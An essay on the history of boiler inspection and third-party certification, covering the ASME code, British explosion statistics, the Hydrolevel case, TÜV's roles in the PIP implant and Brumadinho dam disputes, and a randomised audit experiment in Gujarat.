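The district attorney found no evidence that anyone was criminally responsible. He said the person morally responsible was whoever had devised this type of boiler.

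Although the crack was hidden from inspectors, they could easily tell that a boiler had a lap seam. The insurer had known about the danger for at least eight years and had urged makers to work more carefully, yet it went on insuring boilers with lap seams. It could have refused them or charged more, but owners might then have gone to another company. Fitch's discussion of premiums covers the type of boiler, the trade and the location, but doesn't mention seams.

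The insurer also bore only part of the cost of a disaster like the one at Brockton. Fitch puts the property loss there at about $250,000, and says that until a few years before he wrote, insurers considered about $5,000 of insurance per boiler a proper average. If the Grover boiler had an average policy, the insurer's share was about 2 percent of the property loss, not counting the deaths and injuries.

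### Massachusetts and the engineers' code

After another shoe factory boiler exploded, at Lynn in December 1906, Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 to set binding standards for building and inspecting boilers. Ohio followed with its own rules in 1911. Boilermakers sold across state lines, so they might now have to build the same boiler differently for each state.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional body, set up a committee in 1911 to write one code that every state could use. Its seven members were two boilermakers, a manufacturer of materials, an engineer from a boiler insurer, two professors and a consulting engineer. They consulted the industry on drafts, and the society adopted the code in early 1915 as its 1914 edition.

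The code addressed the hidden crack by changing how boilers were built. In a new boiler more than 36 inches across, the plates along a lengthwise seam had to meet edge to edge, with steel strips riveted over both sides of the join. This kept the shell round, so pressure did not bend the plates in the same way. The boiler at Brockton was 72 inches across and the one at Rochester 66, so the code would have banned both designs. It also required a factor of safety of five for new boilers, the figure the Manchester association recommended.

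Thousands of lap-seam boilers were already in use, and banning them all at once would have shut down many factories. So the code set an age limit of 20 years for the common horizontal type if it worked at more than 50 pounds of pressure, with a grace period for old boilers. This was a crude way to deal with a crack that nobody could find, since the Brockton boiler burst when it was 13 years old and the Rochester boiler when it was four.

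The code provided the agreed safety standard that British inspectors had lacked in 1900. An inspector could now reject a new boiler by citing a published rule about its seams. But firms with money at stake had helped write the rules, and the first committee had no member from the unions or the factories that used boilers. The danger of this arrangement became clear much later in the Hydrolevel case, in which a manufacturer used its influence in the society against a competitor.

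A private society could not force anyone to follow its code, so states and cities had to adopt it. Massachusetts General Laws' *Duties of Board of Boiler Rules* (2021) still allows the state's board to write its own rules or adopt those of a "recognized engineering organization". The board that reviews the rules can also include industry members. Maine Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* (1961) gave one appointed seat each to boiler owners, boilermakers, operating engineers and insurers.

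### The National Board and commissioned inspectors

A state might not trust an inspection done in another state, even when both used the same code. If an Ohio maker built a boiler for a factory in Massachusetts, an inspector acceptable to Massachusetts had to see it before it was finished. In 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, brought together officials from other states and cities to form the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The Board set common qualifications for inspectors and commissioned those who met them, so a state could accept the work of an inspector it had not examined itself.

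Most of these inspectors did not work for a government. The Massachusetts law *Persons authorized to inspect boilers* leaves inspection to state staff or insurance company inspectors. For boilers made outside Massachusetts, it also accepts other National Board inspectors approved by the state's chief of inspections. An insurer's inspector must hold a state certificate of competency. If the boiler meets the rules and the insurer considers it safe, the insurer reports this to the state. The state then issues a certificate that gives the maximum pressure, according to the Massachusetts General Laws' *Insurer's certificate of inspection*.

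This system would have helped with the problem at Redcar, where an insurer found a fault but went on insuring the boilers. An American owner could still leave a strict insurer for another, but the new insurer's inspector had to apply the same code and could lose his state certificate for ignoring it. Inspectors still had to use their own judgment in some cases, such as deciding how much rust an old boiler could stand.

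The inspector's independence also had limits. Maine Legislature's *Legislative Document No. 719*, a bill from the 1950s, provided that the state would not pay insurers' inspectors a salary or expenses. An inspector's certificate lasted only while an authorised boiler insurer employed him. The state could punish an inspector for being too lenient, but he could also lose his certificate if his insurer dismissed him for being too strict and no other insurer hired him. In Oldenburg, the ministry could likewise revoke an association engineer's powers, but his employer was a group of boiler owners rather than an insurer that paid for explosions.

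Insurers could also act between inspections. By 1942 the standard policy let any representative of the insurer who found a dangerous boiler suspend cover immediately, in writing, without waiting for the policy to come up for renewal. Strictly, this stopped only the insurance, as in Britain, although Smith thought it allowed the insurer to stop the boiler at once.

### Boilers without insurance

The insurers did not cover every boiler. Fitch says small, scattered boilers cost more to inspect because an inspector had to make a separate trip to each. Fitch also says sawmill boilers exploded relatively often, partly because of poor care. An old trade article in Maritime History of the Great Lakes counts 1,985 reported explosions in country districts between 1886 and 1896, against 157 in cities and towns, although the towns had far more steam power. According to the article, the people who most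 needed inspection opposed it most violently.

Railway locomotives were mostly uninsured too. The federal government began to regulate their design and inspection a few years before Fitch wrote, and he thought the number of explosions had already fallen noticeably.

In Massachusetts, state inspectors examined factory boilers that were not insured. An ice company at Pittsfield bought a second-hand locomotive boiler from a sawmill in 1906 and used it for only two or three weeks a year. In 1910, after the owner had made changes, a state inspector approved it for 70 pounds per square inch. On 29 December, the first day of that winter's ice harvest, it exploded among men waiting for work and killed 17 of them. The pressure gauge was faulty, so the boiler's operators could not tell whether they were within the inspector's limit.

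## Did inspected boilers explode less often?

In Britain in the 1860s, insured boilers exploded about a third as often as boilers in general. Inspection probably explains part of the difference, but owners who bought insurance also tended to be careful, and insurers turned away some of the boilers they thought dangerous. Historians disagree about how much private inspection lowered the national explosion rate, and the evidence is hard to interpret because nobody knew how many boilers there were.

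### Counting British explosions

Recorded explosions kept rising after the 1850s, and Bartrip gives 483 for the 1860s, with 710 deaths. But the totals for earlier decades are almost certainly too low. Marten wrote that most explosions of the old balloon boilers went unrecorded, because these boilers usually stood alone at collieries and seldom did enough damage to attract attention.

Bartrip's yearly figures for 1870 to 1885 probably contain a misprint, because the number of explosions equals the number of deaths in every year from 1871 to 1875. The death figures are more likely to be correct. They total 396 for 1871–76, close to the 391 deaths that, according to Hansard, the Manchester association counted between the Select Committee's sitting and early 1877. The table below therefore omits the explosion figures for 1871 to 1875.

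| Years | Explosions per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–49 | 10 | 21 |
| 1850–59 | 25 | 49 |
| 1860–69 | 48 | 71 |
| 1870 | 66 | 82 |
| 1871–75 | uncertain | 60 |
| 1876–79 | 46 | 60 |
| 1880–85 | 38 | 39 |
| 1882–99, official count | 70 | 30 |

The last row comes from the Board of Trade's inquiries, which Fenwick summarised in the 1900 debate on his bill (Hansard, *Second Reading*). Explosions seem to have nearly doubled after 1882 while deaths kept falling, probably because the Board was counting different things. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* (Irish Statute Book) defines a "boiler" as any closed vessel that makes steam, heats liquid or takes in steam for heating, so a burst steam-heated pan in a dye works could count. Owners who failed to report an explosion within 24 hours risked a £20 fine, so the Board probably learned of many small accidents that no newspaper would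 have mentioned. An 1890 amendment added ships and mines.

Deaths are a more reliable measure over the whole period, because a death usually led to an inquest regardless of the boiler laws in force. Deaths fell by more than half between the 1860s and the end of the century, although Britain had many more boilers by then.

### Explosions per boiler

To turn these counts into rates, we have to guess how many boilers there were. For the 1860s, Fressoz gives insurers' estimates of 80,000 in one place and 90,000 in another. With 48 explosions a year, the rate would be 5.4 to 6.0 per 10,000 boilers, which matches his figure of about six. But at 200,000 boilers, the highest estimate the Select Committee heard, the rate would have been only 2.4.

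The trend in the explosion rate is a little more certain than its level. Fressoz's estimates for the 1880s range from 100,000 to 120,000 boilers, so 38 explosions a year gives a rate of 3.2 to 3.8 per 10,000 boilers. On these figures, the rate fell by 30 to 47 percent.

Two other figures suggest a much smaller fall. Fressoz's own table gives Britain a rate of 4.9 for 1882–92, and Bryce estimated about five in 1895, the same as in 1871. Both figures probably come from the wider official count. Fressoz's table has about one death for every two explosions, as the official count does, whereas the older series for 1880–85 has about one death per explosion. At Bryce's rate, the 150,000 to 200,000 boilers he assumed in Hansard would have had 75 to 100 explosions a year, which is more than even the official average. He was apparently comparing the wider count in 1895 with a narrower one in 1871.

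### The record of insured boilers

In a Commons debate in the late 1870s, reported in Hansard's *Boiler Explosions Resolution*, Thomas Burt gave figures that help check Fressoz's rate for insured boilers, about two explosions per 10,000 boiler-years (one boiler-year is one boiler working for one year). Burt said the "National Company", presumably Hiller's, had looked after an average of 4,000 boilers for nine years and had six explosions. That is 36,000 boiler-years and a rate of 1.7 per 10,000. Burt's own figure was one explosion per 7,080 boilers, or 1.4 per 10,000, so he may have used a slightly higher boiler count.

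He put the national average at one in 2,000. At that rate the company would have had 18 explosions, and the chance of having six or fewer by luck is about one in a thousand. The real gap may have been wider, because the company would have known about even slight explosions among its own boilers, while the national count depended on someone reporting them. Five of the company's six were so slight that the boiler did not move.

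The company's inspectors had already pointed out defects in five of the six boilers. The only serious explosion happened after the owner neglected a repair the inspector had strongly urged. Better inspection would have done little for these owners, who needed someone able to shut down their boilers.

The Manchester association claimed an even better record. Burt said that no one had died in 25 years from the explosion of a boiler under its inspection, and the MP Joseph Cowen said that none of its boilers had exploded at all. If the association averaged 2,000 boilers over those years, it would have had about ten explosions at the insurers' rate of two per 10,000 boilers a year, so a record of none is hard to believe. Cowen also made a weaker claim, that no boiler had exploded if the association had inspected it and the owner had followed its advice. This leaves out the owners who ignored the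 advice, who were the most likely to have an explosion. By 1896 the association did admit that one of its boilers had exploded, out of 44 explosions it had recorded that year, and blamed "peculiar circumstances", as Grace's Guide notes.

Other MPs in the debate were less impressed. Staveley Hill, who had sat on the Select Committee, said the one relevant society claimed to have prevented at most about half of explosions. The ironmaster Lowthian Bell knew of boilers that had exploded immediately after an inspector pronounced them safe.

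### Bartrip and Fressoz

Bartrip concludes that private inspection was "never effective in controlling explosions" because it was voluntary and too few owners accepted it, though he calls the inspectors' safety records good. Fressoz credits the insurers with bringing down the British explosion rate from the 1870s onward.

Bartrip and Fressoz mostly describe different years. Bartrip's evidence on coverage comes from 1870, when inspectors covered fewer than one boiler in five, while the decline Fressoz reports came as insurers' coverage grew to about half. An inspection service with few customers can help them a lot and still barely affect the national total. Bartrip also lists private inspection among the possible reasons for the later fall in deaths, so his verdict is less absolute than it sounds. Fressoz accepts that the uninsured half remained more dangerous than the average French boiler.

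They disagree about what caused the fall. Bartrip thinks technical advances may have been responsible, and he reports a suggestion to the Select Committee that firms paying for inspection already kept their boilers in good order.

Insurers also selected their customers. Burt mentioned one that had declined business because it could not get its safety recommendations carried out. When a boiler it had turned down exploded, the explosion counted against the uninsured, so the insurer's record improved although nobody was any safer.

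### An illustration of self-selection

Simple arithmetic shows how one might separate the effect of inspection from that of self-selection. The figures are rounded, and the rates for uninspected boilers are calculated, not observed.

Suppose that in the 1860s inspectors covered 20 percent of boilers, inspected boilers exploded at a rate of 2, and the average rate for all boilers was 6. The rate for uninspected boilers must then have been 7, because 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6. The table shows what should happen when coverage rises to 50 percent.

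| Illustration | Share inspected | Rate, inspected | Rate, uninspected | Rate, all boilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860s | 20% | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 1880s, if inspection causes the whole gap | 50% | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 1880s, if self-selection causes the whole gap | 50% | 5 or less | 7 or more | 6 |

If inspection makes boilers safer, each new customer's explosion rate drops from 7 to 2, and the national average falls from 6 to 4.5. If inspection has no effect, new customers keep their rate of 7, so the insured group's average rises as the group grows, and the national average stays at 6.

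The rate for the 1880s was 4.9 on the official count and 3.2 to 3.8 on the older one. Both are below 6, so self-selection cannot fully explain the gap unless something else made boilers safer in the same years. The official rate is close to the predicted national rate of 4.5, but this is weaker evidence for inspection than it seems, because the official count included accidents that the 1860s figures left out. Also, if inspection had caused only half the gap, new customers' rate would have fallen to 4.5 instead of 2, and the national average would have been about 5.3, which the data could hardly distinguish from 4.9.

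The insured boilers provide a second test. If self-selection explained everything, their explosion rate should have risen as less careful owners joined. The National company had grown to 7,200 boilers when Burt spoke, but it had no explosions in the latest year. Fressoz finds that insurers' reports from the 1870s to the 1890s described insured boilers as extremely safe. But the insurers wrote those reports themselves, and the most careful of the remaining owners may have joined first. If the next 30 percent of boilers had a rate of only 3 before they joined, the insured average would have risen to no more than 2.6.

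### Steel, rivets and liability

Boilers were getting better. Bartrip notes that makers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865, and began bending the edges of end plates instead of joining them with angle iron in about 1866. In the 1870s they routinely drilled rivet holes and riveted by machine. These riveting changes probably mattered a good deal, because badly matched holes had been a common source of cracks.

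New methods would have lowered the explosion rate only gradually, since some boilers stayed in use for 30 years or more. But insurance also spread gradually, so timing does not help to separate the two effects. Insurers may also have sped up the change to steel, because they charged more for old boilers.

The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 is a less likely cause. Recorded explosions fell from 46 in 1879 to 36 in 1880, the year Parliament passed it, and then stayed between 36 and 42 until 1885. The Act may still have helped keep the number down. Better medical care, another of Bartrip's suggestions, could have reduced deaths but not explosions. The economy may also have played a part. Fressoz reports that explosions rose and fell with it, because owners pushed their boilers harder and put off repairs during booms, and the peak of 1870 came at the start of a boom.

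France is a rough comparison because its boilermakers could also use steel and better riveting, but private inspection spread more slowly there. The French explosion rate fell by 20 percent, from about six in the 1860s to 4.8 in 1882–92. If better boilers caused that fall without much inspection, insurers may have contributed to Britain's larger fall of 30 to 47 percent. Lowering the illustration's 4.5 by 20 percent gives 3.6, which is within the British range for the 1880s.

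The data are too uncertain for that close fit to be strong evidence. The British range depends on guesses about the number of boilers, and the yearly examinations that France required from 1880 may also have contributed to the fall there. The most reasonable reading is that inspection prevented a substantial share of explosions among the boilers it reached, and that better construction lowered the rate for all boilers.

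### How much data a fair comparison needs

Even without self-selection, it takes a great many boilers to measure something as rare as an explosion. The usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here n is the number of boiler-years needed in each group, and r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' chances of a boiler exploding in a given year. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 7 and 2 per 10,000, n = 7.84 × 0.0009 / 0.0005², or about 28,000.

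Longridge's company, at its 1865 size, would have collected 28,000 boiler-years of data in under three years. The Manchester association, at its 1874 size, would have needed more than ten. Over 28,000 boiler-years, one would expect about 20 explosions in the uninspected group and five or six in the inspected group, so a few missing reports could change the answer.

Detecting a smaller effect takes far more data. If inspection lowered the rate only from 7 to 4.5, the comparison would require about 144,000 boiler-years for inspected boilers, or 14 years of records from Longridge's company, and the same number of boiler-years for uninspected ones.

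British insurers together covered enough boilers to rule out luck as the reason inspected boilers exploded less often. But owners chose whether to join, and more data of the same kind would not have removed this self-selection. To remove it, someone would have had to choose at random which boilers to inspect, or at least compare the same boilers before and after their owners joined. The Mannheim and Magdeburg engineers came closest to the second method by reporting falling fault counts, but they counted defects rather than explosions.

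### Four countries compared

Fressoz compares four countries for 1882–92. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The explosion figures for Britain and France look equal, but the French death rate was nearly twice as high. Britain's wide definition of a boiler probably hides a real difference in explosions, although the French death rate may also have been higher because boilers there stood closer to people.

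Germany's low explosion rate is the best evidence for inspecting every boiler. TÜV Rheinland reports 18 explosions among 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from 3.0 to 1.0 per 10,000 boilers. German owners could not legally avoid inspection, so self-selection cannot explain the low rate. However, at least 80,000 of the 140,000 boilers must have been less than twenty years old, and newer boilers would have exploded less often under any system. The figures also do not show whether association engineers did better than state officials, because they combine boilers inspected by both.

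The American rate is the least certain. The Hartford company counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The handbook *Steam* gives 198 for 1887 and adds that many others doubtless went unrecorded. A rate of 20 per 10,000 boilers would mean the whole country had about 100,000 boilers, yet the Hartford company alone insured some 62,000 by the end of 1896. Either the company insured more than half of American boilers, which is hard to reconcile with Fressoz's statement that it failed to attract customers, or the country had many more boilers and a lower explosion rate. With 200,000 boilers, the rate would have been about 10 per 10,000, still twice the British rate.

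Lack of inspection was one reason for the high American rate. Sawmills and other woodworking mills, which were often remote and poorly supervised, accounted for 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880. Fitch also blamed a national habit of hurry and the rapid growth of American industry.

Fitch does not give an explosion rate for insured boilers, but the Hartford company's accounts allow a rough check. At the supposed national average rate of 20, the boilers it insured would have had about 124 explosions in 1896, and its actual losses that year work out to only about $700 per explosion. That is very little, since owners commonly insured a boiler for several thousand dollars and the company also paid for deaths and injuries. Its boilers therefore probably exploded less often than the supposed average, though self-selection could explain this as easily as it could in Britain.

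The effect of the engineers' code of 1914 would be even harder to isolate, because many old lap-seam boilers stayed in use and any benefit would have come slowly. Fitch already expected American casualties to fall over the next decade for other reasons, including new workers' compensation laws and the efforts of liability insurers.

### Federal inspectors on the railways

American locomotives provide some evidence on public inspectors. A new federal Bureau of Locomotive Inspection enforced mandatory rules for railways and claimed credit for the improvement in safety. Aldrich's *Running Out of Steam* (2007) tests that claim for the years 1912 to 1940, using published and unpublished records.

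He finds that the Bureau's work sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s. The Bureau won compliance largely by stressing how the railways would benefit. Part of its effect came from reducing agency problems, in which the people who act for a company do not do what is best for it. For example, a foreman under pressure to keep engines running might put off a repair that the railway's owners would have wanted.

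Aldrich's statistical model for 1923–1932 supports the finding that inspection improved safety but also suggests that the gains were expensive. The improvement stalled after 1932. Because the rules were compulsory, self-selection is less of a problem here than with the British insurers. But as with the steamboats after 1852, there was no similar group of uninspected boilers for comparison.

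## Conflicts of interest in established inspection bodies, 1919 to 2026

By 1919 a private engineering society, ASME, was writing the boiler code that American states enforced, and private inspectors' findings had legal force in the United States and Germany. Similar bodies later certified medical implants and dams. People who had never met an inspector relied on the certificates, so manufacturers and owners had more to gain from influencing certification. Disputes over a boiler part, a breast implant and a Brazilian dam raised the question of whose interests the certifying bodies served. An experiment in India tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit.

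### The Hydrolevel case

By the early 1980s, 46 American states and all but one Canadian province had adopted ASME's boiler code, according to the US Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for these devices for decades, sold one with a float that sank with the water and tripped a switch. In the mid-1960s a competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a fixed probe that cut the fuel when the water dropped below it. Hydrolevel added a short time delay so that the probe wouldn't react to every dip as the water surged and bubbled.

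In early 1971 an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, switched to the probe. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Its chairman was T. R. Hardin, an executive vice president of the Hartford boiler insurance company. After a meeting with other McDonnell & Miller officials, James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it in a way they thought would lead ASME to answer no.

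The letter went out under the name of another McDonnell & Miller vice president. ASME's staff passed it, as usual, to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who therefore answered a question he had helped to write. Because he treated his answer as an "unofficial communication", he did not have to consult the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

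Hardin answered that a time delay left "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The appeals court pointed out that this did not follow from the code. A probe with a delay is safe if it sits farther above the limit than the water can fall during the delay.

McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that the Hydrolevel device failed the code. Hydrolevel complained in 1972, and by then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first answer and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers still resisted the device. In 1974 ASME held an internal inquiry and concluded that all its officials had acted properly, but it did not discover that James had been involved in the original letter. His role became public in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

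Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the Hartford company for $75,000. The judgment does not record what Hardin personally stood to gain. But the conglomerate ITT held a controlling interest in the Hartford company and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year.

That left ASME as the only defendant, and the trial court ordered it to pay more than $7 million. The appeals court agreed that ASME was liable but found the amount excessive and sent it back for recalculation. ASME argued that it should not be liable for volunteers who had acted to benefit themselves or their employers. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three. Five of the six justices held that Hardin had "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders could reasonably take his answer as the society's. They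 also held that the answer did damage because of ASME's reputation. They added that if the society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it could protect itself by knowing as little as possible about what its officials did. The sixth, Chief Justice Burger, relied only on the jury's finding that ASME had adopted the conduct.

Justice Powell noted in his dissent that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that it might stop answering them if one dishonest reply could ruin it. By then, ASME had responded to the affair with another safeguard, publishing every written inquiry with its answer. In a few cases, the review led it to correct an answer.

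This conflict of interest made the code too strict, to one company's benefit, whereas such conflicts usually make inspectors too lenient. A McDonnell & Miller executive wrote in 1973 that James was skilled at getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in the company's favour, and credited this with helping it win more than 70 percent of the market. British boiler inspectors had lobbied Parliament for laws that suited them, but James could influence the rules from inside the body that wrote them.

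### From boiler associations to TÜV companies

In the 1930s the Nazi government brought the German boiler associations under state control. In 1938 it reorganised them into regional technical inspection associations, or *Technische Überwachungsvereine* (TÜV), each with its own district. The TÜV kept their districts after the war, and factory owners had to use the local TÜV for most legally required inspections. Owners could complain about prices or delays, but they could not replace a strict inspector with a lenient one.

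From the 1990s, European and German reforms opened much of this work to competition. The associations moved their inspection business into companies, and mergers left a few large groups, including TÜV Süd, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV Nord. These groups now compete worldwide for customers, most of whom do not belong to any association. A Prussian boiler owner who left his association after 1872 returned to state inspection, whereas a manufacturer unhappy with one TÜV company can often hire another.

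### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Under European law, the maker of a higher-risk medical device needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess such products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired TÜV Rheinland, which certified that PIP's implants met the safety rules.

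PIP filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the approved gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was required to check only the manufacturing process, not the implants, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

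No court ruling described here found that TÜV Rheinland knew about the silicone. The criminal case ended in 2018 with the conviction of PIP executives, and the final ruling recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of their fraud, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018). But a deceived company can also be negligent, so the civil courts had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the fraud.

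The courts took more than ten years to address TÜV Rheinland's liability and contradicted each other. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found the company liable in a case brought by six distributors and 1,700 women. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, and hundreds of women then faced having to repay their damages. The European Court of Justice considered the duties of notified bodies in a separate German case. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) describes that case as clarifying the bodies' role more than deciding whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. The court held that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not comply.

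The French supreme court, the Cour de cassation, applied this rule in 2018 and overturned the decision that had cleared TÜV Rheinland. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the court reasoned that because a TÜV Rheinland company had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records, the company should have investigated further. It might then have found that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

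In February 2021 the Aix court ruled against TÜV Rheinland, citing the "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made. It ordered the company to pay each plaintiff €3,000 in a case involving more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Other appeal courts reached very different decisions that year, and both sides appealed again. The Cour de cassation issued four decisions in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the court held in two more rulings in 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced visits, or visits prompted by the circumstances, that could have exposed the defect.

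Courts have established that PIP committed fraud, and one appeals court has found that TÜV Rheinland failed to make proper checks. None of these rulings established that TÜV Rheinland's auditors overlooked anything in order to keep PIP as a customer. An independent auditor could have made the same mistake by examining only the factory's procedures, just as France's salaried mining engineers had examined only the outside of boilers. The courts mostly pointed to remedies in the inspection itself, including unannounced visits, which were already in the Prussian rules of 1872.

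### TÜV Süd and the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back iron ore mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mud killed 270 people, or 272 in counts that include two unborn babies. The mining company Vale operated the dam and had hired a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV Süd to assess it. The subsidiary had certified the dam as stable four months before the collapse, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by the European human rights group ECCHR.

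The main dispute is over what the inspectors knew. Engineers judge a dam by its stability factor, which compares the dam's strength with the load on it, much as a boiler's factor of safety does. An account in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* alleges that TÜV Süd's employees saw that the dam did not reach the required factor. It says they used a new and faulty method of calculation that gave an acceptable result, instead of refusing the certificate.

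About 1,500 claimants, including relatives, survivors and local municipalities, are suing TÜV Süd in Munich for more than €600 million. Their lawyer, Jan Erik Spangenberg, says that Brazilian staff had concerns and gave a presentation to a German engineer, and that the decision to certify the dam came immediately afterwards. Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*, also reports that the first witness, a Brazilian engineer, testified in December 2026 that colleagues had seen the German engineer as a kind of superior. The German engineer's role matters because the court has to decide whether TÜV Süd, the German parent company, shares responsibility for what happened in Brazil.

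TÜV Süd denies liability. It has said its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. In 2021 one of its lawyers argued that a dam's operator is responsible for its stability, and noted that Vale had agreed to pay €6 billion in damages, according to Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*.

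The Munich court has not ruled on liability, and an attempt at a settlement failed in 2021. In May 2026 the court heard an expert on Brazilian liability law, which governs the claims, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. The court was still waiting for technical reports on the dam when the hearings resumed on 2 December, the Catholic news agency KNA reported in *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026).

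The criminal cases are also unfinished. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV Süd manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019 but have not decided whether to bring charges. They expect to finish by early 2027, and the time limit for prosecution runs out in January 2029. In Brazil, hearings against 17 defendants began in February 2026 and will continue into 2027 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Brazil*, 2026). In June, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice took up requests that could invalidate the case (Costa, *Brumadinho*, 2026).

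TÜV Süd certified the dam at Brumadinho and the dam collapsed, but the claimants' assertion that its staff knew the dam was unsafe remains an allegation. If the allegation is true, it weakens Houldsworth's argument that the insurer at Redcar would never have certified boilers its own engineers had criticised, because the inspectors at Brumadinho would have signed despite similar doubts.

### The Gujarat experiment

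*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which tested whether payment by the client changes what inspectors report. Court cases cannot easily show whether it does, because nobody can see what the same inspectors would have done if someone else had paid them.

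Starting in 1996, a court-ordered scheme required Gujarat's more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured water and air pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Like the American steamboat inspectors of 1838, the auditors depended on fees from the people they inspected. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

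The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

| | Usual system | Experimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-inspection | None that auditors expected | 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
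| Pay linked to accuracy | No | In the second year only |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-inspections, or back-checks. They typically visited a plant about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. Near the end of the second year, they also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors in advance.

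Under the usual system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. Many of these readings were just below the legal limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very low ones would have. Under the new rules, the share of these false readings fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more accurately at the plants where the new rules applied than at their other plants, so the rules did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

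About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that the plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much pollution varied between plants. The dirtiest plants improved most. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Accurate audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

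Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so the experiment can show their combined effect but not how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, and Duflo and colleagues find signs that it improved reporting further. This evidence is weaker because they did not randomize the bonus separately.

They think the parts depend on each other. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still attract customers. With only a higher fee, auditors could keep the money and invent the readings. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the work. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

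Extra profit probably doesn't explain the auditors' honesty. The new system paid them about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to the auditors' costs. An average auditor would have earned more by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent numbers.

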